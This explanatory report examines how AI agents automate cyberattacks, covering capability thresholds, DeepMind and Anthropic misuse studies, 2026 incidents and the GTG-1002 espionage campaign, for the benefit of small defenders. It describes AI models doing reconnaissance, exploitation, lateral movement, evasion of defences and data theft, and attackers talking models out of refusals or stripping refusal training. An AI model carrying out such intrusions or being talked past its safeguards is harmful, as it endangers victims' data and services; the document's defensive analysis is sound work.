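# When AI Can Automate Cyberattacks: Capability Thresholds and the Burden on Small Defenders

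## The stages of a cyberattack and what a capability threshold is

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from, disrupt or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminals attack mostly for money, and states for spying or sabotage. For decades, people planned these attacks and did nearly all of the thinking, using software to speed up single tasks. Since 2025, AI agents, which are AI models that plan and act through software tools over many steps, have been able to carry out much of an attack with little human help.

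The companies that build the most capable AI models have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger protections against misuse. Governments test the same models on simulated networks. Most of the organisations that might be attacked have no part in either effort. A school, a clinic or a small charity has few or no security staff, and it needs to know whether an AI-run attack on a place like itself has become practical. Public accounts often make that hard to judge because they use "AI cyberattack" for a laboratory demonstration, a criminal's questions to a chatbot and a break-in that an AI agent ran from start to finish. These call for quite different responses.

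### One intrusion, stage by stage

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Dividing an intrusion into reconnaissance, initial access, lateral movement, and theft or damage suits the AI cases better, because it separates movement inside a network from the harm at the end.

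DPP Law, a Merseyside firm that handles criminal cases and actions against the police, suffered an ordinary cyberattack in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the firm. The ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025) outlines the attack.

Reconnaissance means finding out what systems a target runs and which of them are exposed. The attacker needs only one promising way in. At the law firm DPP, it was an old case management system. DPP had retired the system in 2019 but kept it running because the firm had to hold files for six years, according to Legal Futures' *ICO fines law firm £60,000 after dark web publishes client data*.

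For initial access, the attacker must use that knowledge to get into the system, either with a working login or through exploitation, which means using a weakness to make a system do what its owner does not allow. The intruders at DPP took control of an administrator account that dated from 2001 and had unrestricted access across the network. DPP told the regulator that it did not know the account's password and could not reset it; only the supplier that had set up the account knew it.

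The first machine or account an attacker compromises rarely holds the valuable files, so the attacker usually has to move to others in the same network. This is called lateral movement, and it requires the attacker to understand an unfamiliar system, find what is worth taking and avoid notice. An administrator's account makes all of this much easier, and the DPP intruders used one to move across the network.

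The last stage is theft or damage. The attackers took more than 32GB of data, including court bundles and police body-camera footage, and DPP had trouble accessing its own systems for over a week. The firm learned that files had been stolen only when the National Crime Agency called in July to say they were on the dark web. The Law Gazette reported that DPP disputed the regulator's conclusions and said it would appeal.

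Defenders use ATT&CK to describe attacks in more detail than four stages allow. It is a free catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains as a common language. The October version in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) sorts attacks on ordinary office and cloud networks into 15 tactics (the attacker's aims) and 227 techniques (the ways of achieving them). It now includes AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

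### Why skilled labour was the limit

Parts of this work were automated long before language models. The NCSC's 2016 paper distinguishes "commodity" tools, which anyone can find online and use with little skill, from "bespoke" tools, which specialists build for a purpose. The most expensive bespoke tools exploit a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Attackers of every skill level try commodity tools first because they often work. But the tools lacked judgement, so a person had to work on one victim at a time, reading the results of a scan, choosing the next move, trying something else when it failed, and recognising which of ten thousand files would hurt the victim most.

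Criminals coped by dividing the labour. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, published in 2023 by the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, describes how this works. One group gathers logins and footholds in bulk, another buys the promising ones, and a third supplies the ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Big operations needed paid staff. *Organised Cybercrime*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Conti, a ransomware group that has since shut down, at one point employed between 65 and 100 people. Most attackers took whatever victims turned up, because few victims ever pay and singling out one organisation was therefore less profitable.

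The scarcity of experts did not keep small organisations safe. The two agencies also found that most ransomware incidents involved no sophisticated technique, only neglected basics such as missing updates and weak passwords. Skill limited how many victims an attacker could work through, and how thoroughly, more than it limited who could be a victim. AI could remove that limit on scale and thoroughness. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argued that attackers can use language models to tailor attacks to individual victims at a scale that once required experts. It predicted that ordinary people would need precautions that only officials, dissidents and the wealthy had needed before.

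### Advice, tools and agents

How much labour AI saves an attacker depends on what it does. If a model only answers questions, a person still has to type every command. If it writes working tools, the attacker doesn't have to program them but still has to run the operation. An AI agent receives a goal, runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. It does this through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to chain steps together.

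In the DPP case, an AI adviser might have explained an unfamiliar records system to the intruder, and an AI tool-writer might have written a program to sort the stolen files. An AI agent might have done everything between the first login and the theft, and the person in charge could have run several more agents against other firms that same night. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) between AI that augments a person and AI that operates independently. Attacks in which AI assists a person stop when that person runs out of knowledge or time, but autonomous attacks could run continuously against many targets.

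Real cases fall between these types. A person may choose the victim and approve the theft while an agent does everything in between, so the word "autonomous" is of little use without knowing which decisions people made. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that TechInformed summarised, concluded early in the year that models could assist at many steps but could not reliably execute a long attack without people. The agents in its evidence issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Tests later in 2026 made that conclusion out of date. The failures are still useful for identifying where a human operator might have had to step in, and a good account of an "autonomous" attack will include whether one did.

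### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the "if" in an "if-then" rule. *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024), a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the general form of these rules. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or even further development until they are. A rule for cyberattacks might be that if a model can break into a well-defended company network by itself, then only vetted users may have it and the developer must guard it against theft. Such rules are appealing because people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

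It is hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Developers can't have it attack real companies as a test, so they use easier substitutes. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because the real task is harder. Some developers therefore leave a margin by acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Testers can also underestimate a model if they give it a poor scaffold, or overestimate it if it memorised the answers in training.

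A rule could also be triggered by the computing power used in training, which is simple to measure but only loosely related to danger, or by an estimate of the risk itself, which is what matters but is very hard to calculate. The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers had settled on capabilities as the compromise. Their cyber thresholds are mostly of two kinds. The first is based on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and is met when a model lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks. The second is met when a model can complete an attack from end to end with no human involved. OpenAI applied a rule of this second kind when it rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical".

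Capability thresholds have two weaknesses that matter for small defenders. First, developers write that uplift must be "significant" or "material" and then decide themselves what that means. The Forum, which represents those developers, acknowledges this. Second, several thresholds refer to well-protected targets. That is reasonable for a rule about catastrophes, but a model can be well below such a threshold, unable to defeat a bank's security team, and still be good enough to empty a primary school's file server.

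### Five conditions for a practical attack

Crossing a threshold says something about what a model can do. Whether an attack is practical depends on five separate conditions, which the word tends to run together:

1. The model can do the task, in the sense that it has done it at least once.
2. It does the task reliably.
3. It does the task cheaply enough to be worth the attacker's while.
4. Attackers can get the model without effective safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that are supposed to stop misuse.
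5. It succeeds against the defences that the target really has.

Reliability is a separate condition because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a 20-step chain only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Recovery matters so much because an agent that notices a failed step and tries again can finish the chain more often.

However, a low success rate does not always protect the victim. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. At a hypothetical $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, the average is $500, which a criminal with thousands of possible victims might gladly pay. The same model may be useless to a spy who wants to enter one particular ministry and stay unnoticed there, because the spy cannot risk 49 failures that might be detected.

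Published costs also need careful comparison because they often cover different things. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that GPT-4, by now a very old model, could exploit an already public flaw for a few dollars. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) judged that its attacks were probably still too expensive to make a profit. Both can be right, because the first figure is the price of a single step, while the second judgement covers the whole route from a victim's data to the attacker's income. The second paper also expected its finding to expire soon, because models are getting cheaper relative to human labour.

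Availability depends on who controls the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and ban users, though determined users have often talked models out of their refusals. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download, loses that control and cannot recall the copies. The Carnegie Endowment's primer notes that anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the refusal training, however well it resisted persuasion.

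Most test results come from environments with few defences. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester tells the model that there is something to find and roughly what it is. A cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks safely, is more realistic, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that ranges may have no defenders. Success on such a range could overstate a model's chances against a large company, where people watch for intruders around the clock, but it is less clear that it overstates them against a small one.

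### Small and public-interest systems

Small and public-interest systems are those of schools, clinics, local authorities, charities, small firms, volunteer software projects and public services. They hold much the same kinds of sensitive records as large companies, often on older equipment and with nobody whose main job is security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 76% of large businesses have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses, the smallest category. About 44% of micro businesses rely on an outside security provider. This can be sensible, but it can also leave an organisation unable to control part of its own network, as DPP found with its supplier's password.

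A public body can be stretched in the same way. Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, had 5 of its 17 IT posts vacant when ransomware struck on 7 November 2023. *Cyber-attack affecting operations and services* (2025), from Scotland's local-government watchdog, the Accounts Commission, gives the timeline. Servers began to drop offline between 3am and 5am. Staff at first suspected a technical fault, recognised the attack early that morning, and had begun to isolate servers by 1.50pm. By then the attackers had been given most of a working day. They encrypted every server, and the council put its direct costs at about £0.95 million, excluding staff time. Its accounting ledger did not work again until October 2024.

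The auditors would not say that better controls would have prevented the attack, because better-protected organisations have also fallen victim. Specialist investigators never established how the intruders gained initial access. A victim that cannot establish even this is unlikely to be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack, so the best evidence about AI in real attacks tends to come from the companies whose models the attackers used.

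## Two studies of which attack stages AI is used for

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published studies that sort records of AI misuse by attack stage. In its March 2025 study, DeepMind used the records to design tests of what a model could do. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic counted what attackers had used its Claude models for. Most attackers wanted help with preparation, and few used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and Google were both describing attackers who left far more of the intrusion to AI agents.

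### Which stage costs an attacker most

In early 2025, a developer could report what share of hacking puzzles its model solved, but defenders couldn't tell from this which protections to strengthen. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem for DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers. The hacking groups in these records came from more than 20 countries, and most were persistent and state-backed.

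Many of these attempts were modest, with users looking up published flaws, researching an organisation's staff, making fraudulent emails more persuasive, or wanting help to find the sensitive documents among many stolen files. The examples came from every stage of an attack, but in nearly all of them the AI gave advice or wrote tools while a person ran the operation.

The researchers used these records, incident databases and expert advice to draw up a set of typical attack chains. They write of seven but list six: phishing, malware, flooding a service until it fails, intercepting traffic between two parties, attacking a website's database, and zero-day attacks. For each chain they looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most from human attackers. They considered the time, labour and expertise each stage requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. In a zero-day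 attack the main bottleneck is finding the flaw, which can take specialists months. In phishing, much of the effort goes into learning enough about the target to write a convincing message.

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work: 80 to find a way in, 5 to write the malware and 15 for everything else. A model that writes the malware instantly saves the attacker only 5 hours. A model that cuts the search for a way in to a tenth saves 72, and the attacker can now complete three intrusions in less time than one used to take. The other 20 hours then make up most of the 28 that remain, so the bottleneck moves. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore wanted to repeat the measurement as models improved, much as statisticians track inflation by repricing a basket of typical goods. Hours saved understate the gain for an attacker who lacks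 a skill altogether, because a stage that was impossible becomes possible.

The argument is sound, but where the bottleneck lies depends on the victim. Finding an unknown flaw may well take the most work in an attack on a ministry. In an attack on a firm like DPP, where one old account gave access to the whole network, more of the work probably comes after entry. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how likely each kind of attack was from the behaviour of state-backed groups, so their priorities may fit a ministry better than a school.

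### What a model could do in early 2025

To measure the savings, the DeepMind team and outside partners wrote 50 new capture-the-flag challenges that no model could have seen in training. The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a small, fast model of the time, in a scaffold that let it run up to 30 commands per attempt.

The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of the 8 easy ones and 4 of the 28 medium ones. According to the paper's summary, it failed all 12 hard challenges, but the list of successes includes one hard challenge that it solved in 10% of attempts. Overall, it succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). The results by skill were as follows.

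| Skill | What the challenges involved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible | 40% |
| Malware development | Writing programs for use in an attack | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering public information and mapping networks | 11% |
| Exploitation | Turning a weakness into working access | 6.25% |

These percentages rest on very few successes. A score of 6.25% is one challenge in 16, so one more success would have doubled it. The percentages also measure only the share of challenges solved. The team had proposed combining its results into an overall score for how much a model reduces the cost of attacks, but it published no figures for hours or money saved.

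The order of the skills partly reflects how long the tasks were. Rodriguez and colleagues thought the model did best at avoiding detection because those tasks rarely needed many flawless commands in a row. On longer tasks it made simple typing errors, invented options its tools did not have, fell back on generic plans or kept trying small variations of a plan that had already failed. Some stages therefore looked hard to automate in 2025 mainly because they were long, and they would become easier as models learned to work for longer without a mistake.

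The team concluded that the model could neither run an attack from end to end nor significantly help with a high-impact one, and that AI was giving attackers speed and scale more than new abilities. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for a wider audience, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) judged that models at the time were unlikely to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

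Newer models have made both the scores and the verdict out of date. They have carried out long attacks on the UK government's simulated networks, and they are no longer weak at exploitation, the weakest skill in the table. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. The DeepMind team also warned that testers paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to how AI might help an intruder stay hidden and keep access, and that warning has held up better.

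### What attackers used Claude for

Guru and colleagues studied the misuse of models that anyone could use, and mention Mythos only for comparison. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts with too little detail to classify. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which then had 14 tactics.

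This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. People had tried to use Claude at every stage of an attack, but much more often at some stages than others.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
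| Disabling or tampering with security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The top row supports the DeepMind team's warning. The model the team tested had scored highest at hiding from defenders, and a year later this was what attackers most often wanted from a different company's models. This does not prove that the help was any good, but it does suggest that tests focused only on exploitation would have missed much of the demand.

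The percentages in the table are the shares of accounts that used AI for each tactic at least once. They add up to far more than 100% because one account can appear in several rows. Guru and colleagues also give each tactic's share of observations, meaning its share of all recorded activity. By that measure, lateral movement made up 0.7%, privilege escalation (gaining more powerful access) 2.4%, and data theft and damage 2.8% each. Together these four made up 8.7% of observations, less than evading defences alone.

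Comparing a share of accounts with a share of observations is misleading. Malware development, at 67% of accounts, would look almost a hundred times as common as lateral movement, at 0.7% of observations. When both are counted by accounts, the figures are 560 and 54, a tenfold difference. The 0.7% comes to about 97 observations, or fewer than two for each of the 54 accounts. Neither measure captures importance, since one successful move to a server full of client files can matter more than a dozen requests to tidy up code.

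The 6.5% may be low for reasons other than AI being of little use inside a network. If Anthropic banned someone who was still writing malware, it would have no record of what that person meant to do next. People who write malware to sell may never enter a victim's network, since criminals divide the labour. Some attackers may have used Claude to build their tools and then, once inside, worked by hand or with another company's model.

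The classification also blurs the line between early and late stages, because ATT&CK labels describe what a technique achieves, not whether a model carried it out live or helped to write the tool beforehand. More than half of the accounts used AI to collect data from compromised machines, which could equally describe an agent working in a victim's network or a program that someone wrote in advance to gather files by itself.

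### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clear the user's malicious intent was, the user's technical skill, any intelligence linking the user to known attackers, and efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** The word usually means a software flaw, but here it means how far the model could enable the harm. Interfaces that let a model take actions earn more points than a chat window.
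- **Impact, up to 30 points.** Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators assess the actual or potential consequences.

The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Because it combines such different things, an expert who got little from the model could receive the same total as a beginner whose agent did nearly everything. The third part also includes potential harm, so an account can score high even if no break-in occurred.

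The average account scored 46.8. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that the important change comes when an attacker moves from using AI only to prepare to using it inside a live network. That is plausible, but they also write that lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring, so accounts that did it were bound to score somewhat higher.

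Claude graded its own users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. These grades could be wrong in a consistent way, for instance if Claude mistook a fluent request for expertise. The researchers tested how much this mattered by removing the skill grade from the score, which changed the ranking little. The six highest-risk accounts stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test did not cover the classifiers behind the impact points or the choice to give the score's three parts roughly equal weight.

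### Why skill and breadth predicted so little

Investigators have long treated technical skill and a wide range of techniques as signs of a serious attacker. Guru and colleagues found that both were only weakly related to an account's risk score. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the score after the skill grade was removed from it. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so each measure accounted for only 7% or 8% of the differences in score between accounts.

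Using many techniques is weak evidence of a mature, well-resourced operation, because AI has made it easier and anyone with a subscription can ask for help. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues think might have pointed to such an operation five years earlier.

The clearest example is GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That number of techniques is nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let the model chain techniques, read the result of each step and choose the next one. The version of ATT&CK that the researchers used had no entry for this, so they could use it to record movement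 through a network, but not whether a person or an agent had directed that movement. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques.

The weak correlation with skill shows only that, among the attackers Anthropic caught, expertise was a poor guide to how much they got out of the model. It does not show that expertise has stopped mattering. The score is meant to capture how much AI enabled an attacker, so an expert who needed little help could do great damage and still score lower than a beginner who handed everything to an agent. The sample also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid being caught, which narrows the range of skill and tends to weaken any correlation with it. Even so, the finding is worrying for small organisations, because the attackers they are most likely to face have ordinary skills.

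### Did attackers become more dangerous, or easier to catch?

The share of accounts in the study that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers were moving towards riskier activities without needing to become more skilled.

The stage data show a much smaller change. Between the two halves of the year, searches for user accounts inside a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of tools and other capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes all suggest a shift towards work inside networks. But the median number of techniques stayed at 16, the most common techniques hardly changed, and the researchers describe the concentration on early stages as stable throughout the year.

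The headline figure could move so much further partly because it counts accounts that score above a cutoff. Since 33% of accounts were above it in one half of the year and 56% in the other, the cutoff must be near the middle of the scores, where accounts are probably most concentrated and a small general increase moves many of them past it. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average rise of about 0.6 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would produce the whole change. That would still be a real increase, but less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

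Better detection could produce the same rise with no change in attackers' behaviour. Suppose a third of attackers were always medium risk or higher, and Anthropic at first caught them at the same rate as the rest. If it then became about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier attackers relative to the rest, their share of banned accounts would climb from 33% to 56%. An improvement of that size seems possible over a year in which the company was building up its detection systems. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to the growing number of requests for work inside networks. Better detection of such requests would increase that number too.

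A fairer test would apply one fixed detection rule to both halves of the year, but the researchers do not report one. They do offer some evidence against another explanation, that scores may have risen simply because attackers switched from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the scoring gives more points for agentic tools. Users confined to chat, to programming agents or to direct access for software had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Claude Code was the normal choice in any case, and 80% of the accounts misused it.

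The study also covers only one company's customers. It leaves out people who attack with Gemini, OpenAI's models or open-weight models on their own computers, and those who run their own models have the least reason to fear a ban. A rising share of risky accounts also doesn't show that there were more attackers, because a share can rise while the total falls. The 6.5% for lateral movement is therefore best treated as a description of the accounts Anthropic caught that year, and a weak guide to attackers in general. Checking whether the trend is real requires evidence from other companies or from victims.

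### The reports of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos.

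Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In the same operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another intrusion, the affiliates went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

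A lone French-speaking activist used AI agents against 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist got into at least 14 and took party membership records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student application records that included data on minors. A campaign that broad would previously have needed a team. Several targets were the sort of organisation that has no security team of its own.

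The attacks varied widely in how autonomously the AI worked. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations had Claude run commands and move through victims' networks, but a person made each targeting decision. In the ShinyHunters and activist cases, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Attackers also made the decisions they cared about most themselves, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it.

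All of this involves the late stages that hardly appeared in the 832-account study, but it does not prove that they had become common. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it describes them as untypical of misuse. The periods covered by the two studies also overlap by about four months. The dozen most remarkable of the 832 accounts would probably show a lot of lateral movement as well. The case studies do show that agents can carry out the later stages against real organisations, and that criminals and lone activists, as well as spies, use them for this.

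Anthropic also concludes that agents make it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously not worth the trouble, because they reduce the labour each attack requires while leaving the possible gain much the same. This matters more to small organisations than any single case. It extends the DeepMind team's argument about the cost of attacks by also considering how much an attacker can gain from each target. A charity that could pay only a small ransom was not worth a week of a skilled criminal's time, but attacking it may be worthwhile if an agent can do the work in an afternoon.

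Google's reports offer a partial check because the company sees different users. They also draw on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant examines break-ins from the victim's side, so its evidence does not depend on which accounts an AI company has banned. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. These are mostly the early stages that dominated Anthropic's data from the same period. By May, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to use on an "industrial scale".

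ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* recounts a case from Google's September report in which attackers compromised an organisation's cloud systems and then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the intrusion took place in the second quarter of 2026 and the attackers wanted money. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said it was now safe to assume that every attacker uses AI in some way. If so, knowing that an attack used AI barely distinguishes it from others, and it is more useful to know at which stage the AI was used and how autonomously it acted.

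In November, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that finds flaws in widely used software, writes the code to exploit them and launches the attack without waiting for a person. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not attribute the operation to a named group or a state.

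"End to end" needs some qualification, because the unattended part that Otto describes runs only from the search for a flaw to the break-in. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a network from the inside, but Otto reports no total for victims or stolen data. The autumn reports therefore show two separate changes. In Anthropic's cases AI agents worked further into the victim's network, usually after a person had chosen the target, while in Google's case the earlier stages ran without a person. An attacker who combined the two would need very little labour for any part of an intrusion.

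These break-ins already happen faster than a human defender can respond. *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks* (Kinchlow, 2026) cites research in Google's report on an AI-assisted campaign that compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. That time probably refers to initial access rather than completed thefts, but it was still too short for anyone to intervene between the first victim and the last.

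Evidence on reliability is more mixed. After software makers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days, and most did not work. Google thought AI had probably written many of these. Attempts that take little effort can still be worthwhile even if many fail, and attackers were exploiting a growing number of zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The count does not show how many of those flaws AI found.

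Google's researchers found that the automated tools were fast at the expense of stealth and left conspicuous traces. A company with staff watching its systems might notice those traces in time to limit the damage, but an organisation with nobody reading its alerts could miss them as easily as it would miss subtler ones.

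## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published that November, remains the main account of the case. It was Anthropic's first description of the method later seen in its autumn 2026 cases, in which people picked the victims and AI agents did most of the remaining work.

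The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four, and said the intruders stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims, but told the newspaper that the intruders had not got into the US government. It would not say whether they had tried. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in more than one country.

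### Detection and attribution

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress about how the company found the campaign (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system detected the activity within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group may therefore have had some access to Claude for more than three weeks. When a congressman asked why detection had taken so long, Graham replied that the attackers had put a lot of resources into hiding their activity.

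Anthropic does not mention any victim that noticed the intruders before Anthropic contacted it. If none did, the attack ended because Anthropic, which supplied the AI model, was monitoring its own customers, and the victims' defences contributed little.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence by themselves because they fit anyone in the same time zone and are easy to fake. The overlap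 in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details, and Klein said there was more he could not share. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Journal that cyberattacks are hard to trace and accused the US of smearing China.

Others have been more cautious about attribution. MITRE, which lists the campaign in its ATT&CK catalogue, describes the group's connection to China as "likely". By September 2026 Anthropic itself was calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

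### Who did what

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People dominated the first, and the model's autonomy grew as an attack went on.

| Phase | What the model did alone | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and catalogued hundreds of services | Whether the findings justified going further |
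| Finding weaknesses | Found possible ways in, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Whether to go ahead with exploitation |
| Lateral movement | Collected logins, worked out what each one opened and moved between systems | Whether to use the stolen logins and enter especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
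| Documentation | Recorded what it had found, stolen and done | Nothing, according to Anthropic |

The documentation produced in the last phase let one operator pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. A victim that heard only about the AI-run part of the attack might therefore still have had other intruders to find.

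Anthropic gives typical times for two parts of the work. The model took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and look around inside, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The model took another two to six hours to search a database and extract what was useful, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. Together, the two parts took the model three to ten hours, not counting lateral movement, for which Anthropic gives no figure. An attack at that pace could start after a small office closes and finish before anyone arrives in the morning.

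The approvals came late in both examples. The model had tested the weakness on the victim's systems before anyone approved the break-in. It had downloaded the database records before anyone approved the theft, so the person may have been deciding mainly which records to keep. An operator who approves a step does not necessarily control the work that leads up to it.

### The 80 to 90% figure

The most quoted claim about the campaign is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", meaning the hands-on work of an intrusion rather than deciding whom to attack and when to proceed. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace of activity, the number of requests and the patterns of use, but has not published the calculation or explained what counts as a unit of work. Anthropic also described the figure as a share of the whole campaign in a blog post that accompanied the report, while Graham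 described it to Congress as a share of the tasks.

The 90% figure does not appear to be a share of time. In the two timed examples, people account for only about 3 to 5% of the total time if the shorter times are paired with each other and the longer times with each other. The figure is not a success rate either, since a model can do nine-tenths of the work in 30 attacks and still fail in 26 of them. Some critics nevertheless read it as one. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense, but Anthropic did not claim that they had.

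The figure also leaves out the building of the scaffold, which may have been the largest piece of human work. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. As a hypothetical example, if the attacks took 1,000 hours of hands-on work and the model did 850 of them, its share would be 85%. If people had first spent another 1,000 hours building the scaffold, the model's share of all the work would fall to about 43%. If the group then used the same scaffold for ten such campaigns, the share would rise to about 77%. The preparation therefore matters much more for judging this campaign than for judging what the group could do next.

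Two other problems probably push the figure up. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so its records would omit anything the operators did by hand or with other software. Counting requests also overstates the model's share of the work, because an agent may check hundreds of services where an experienced intruder would check only the most likely few.

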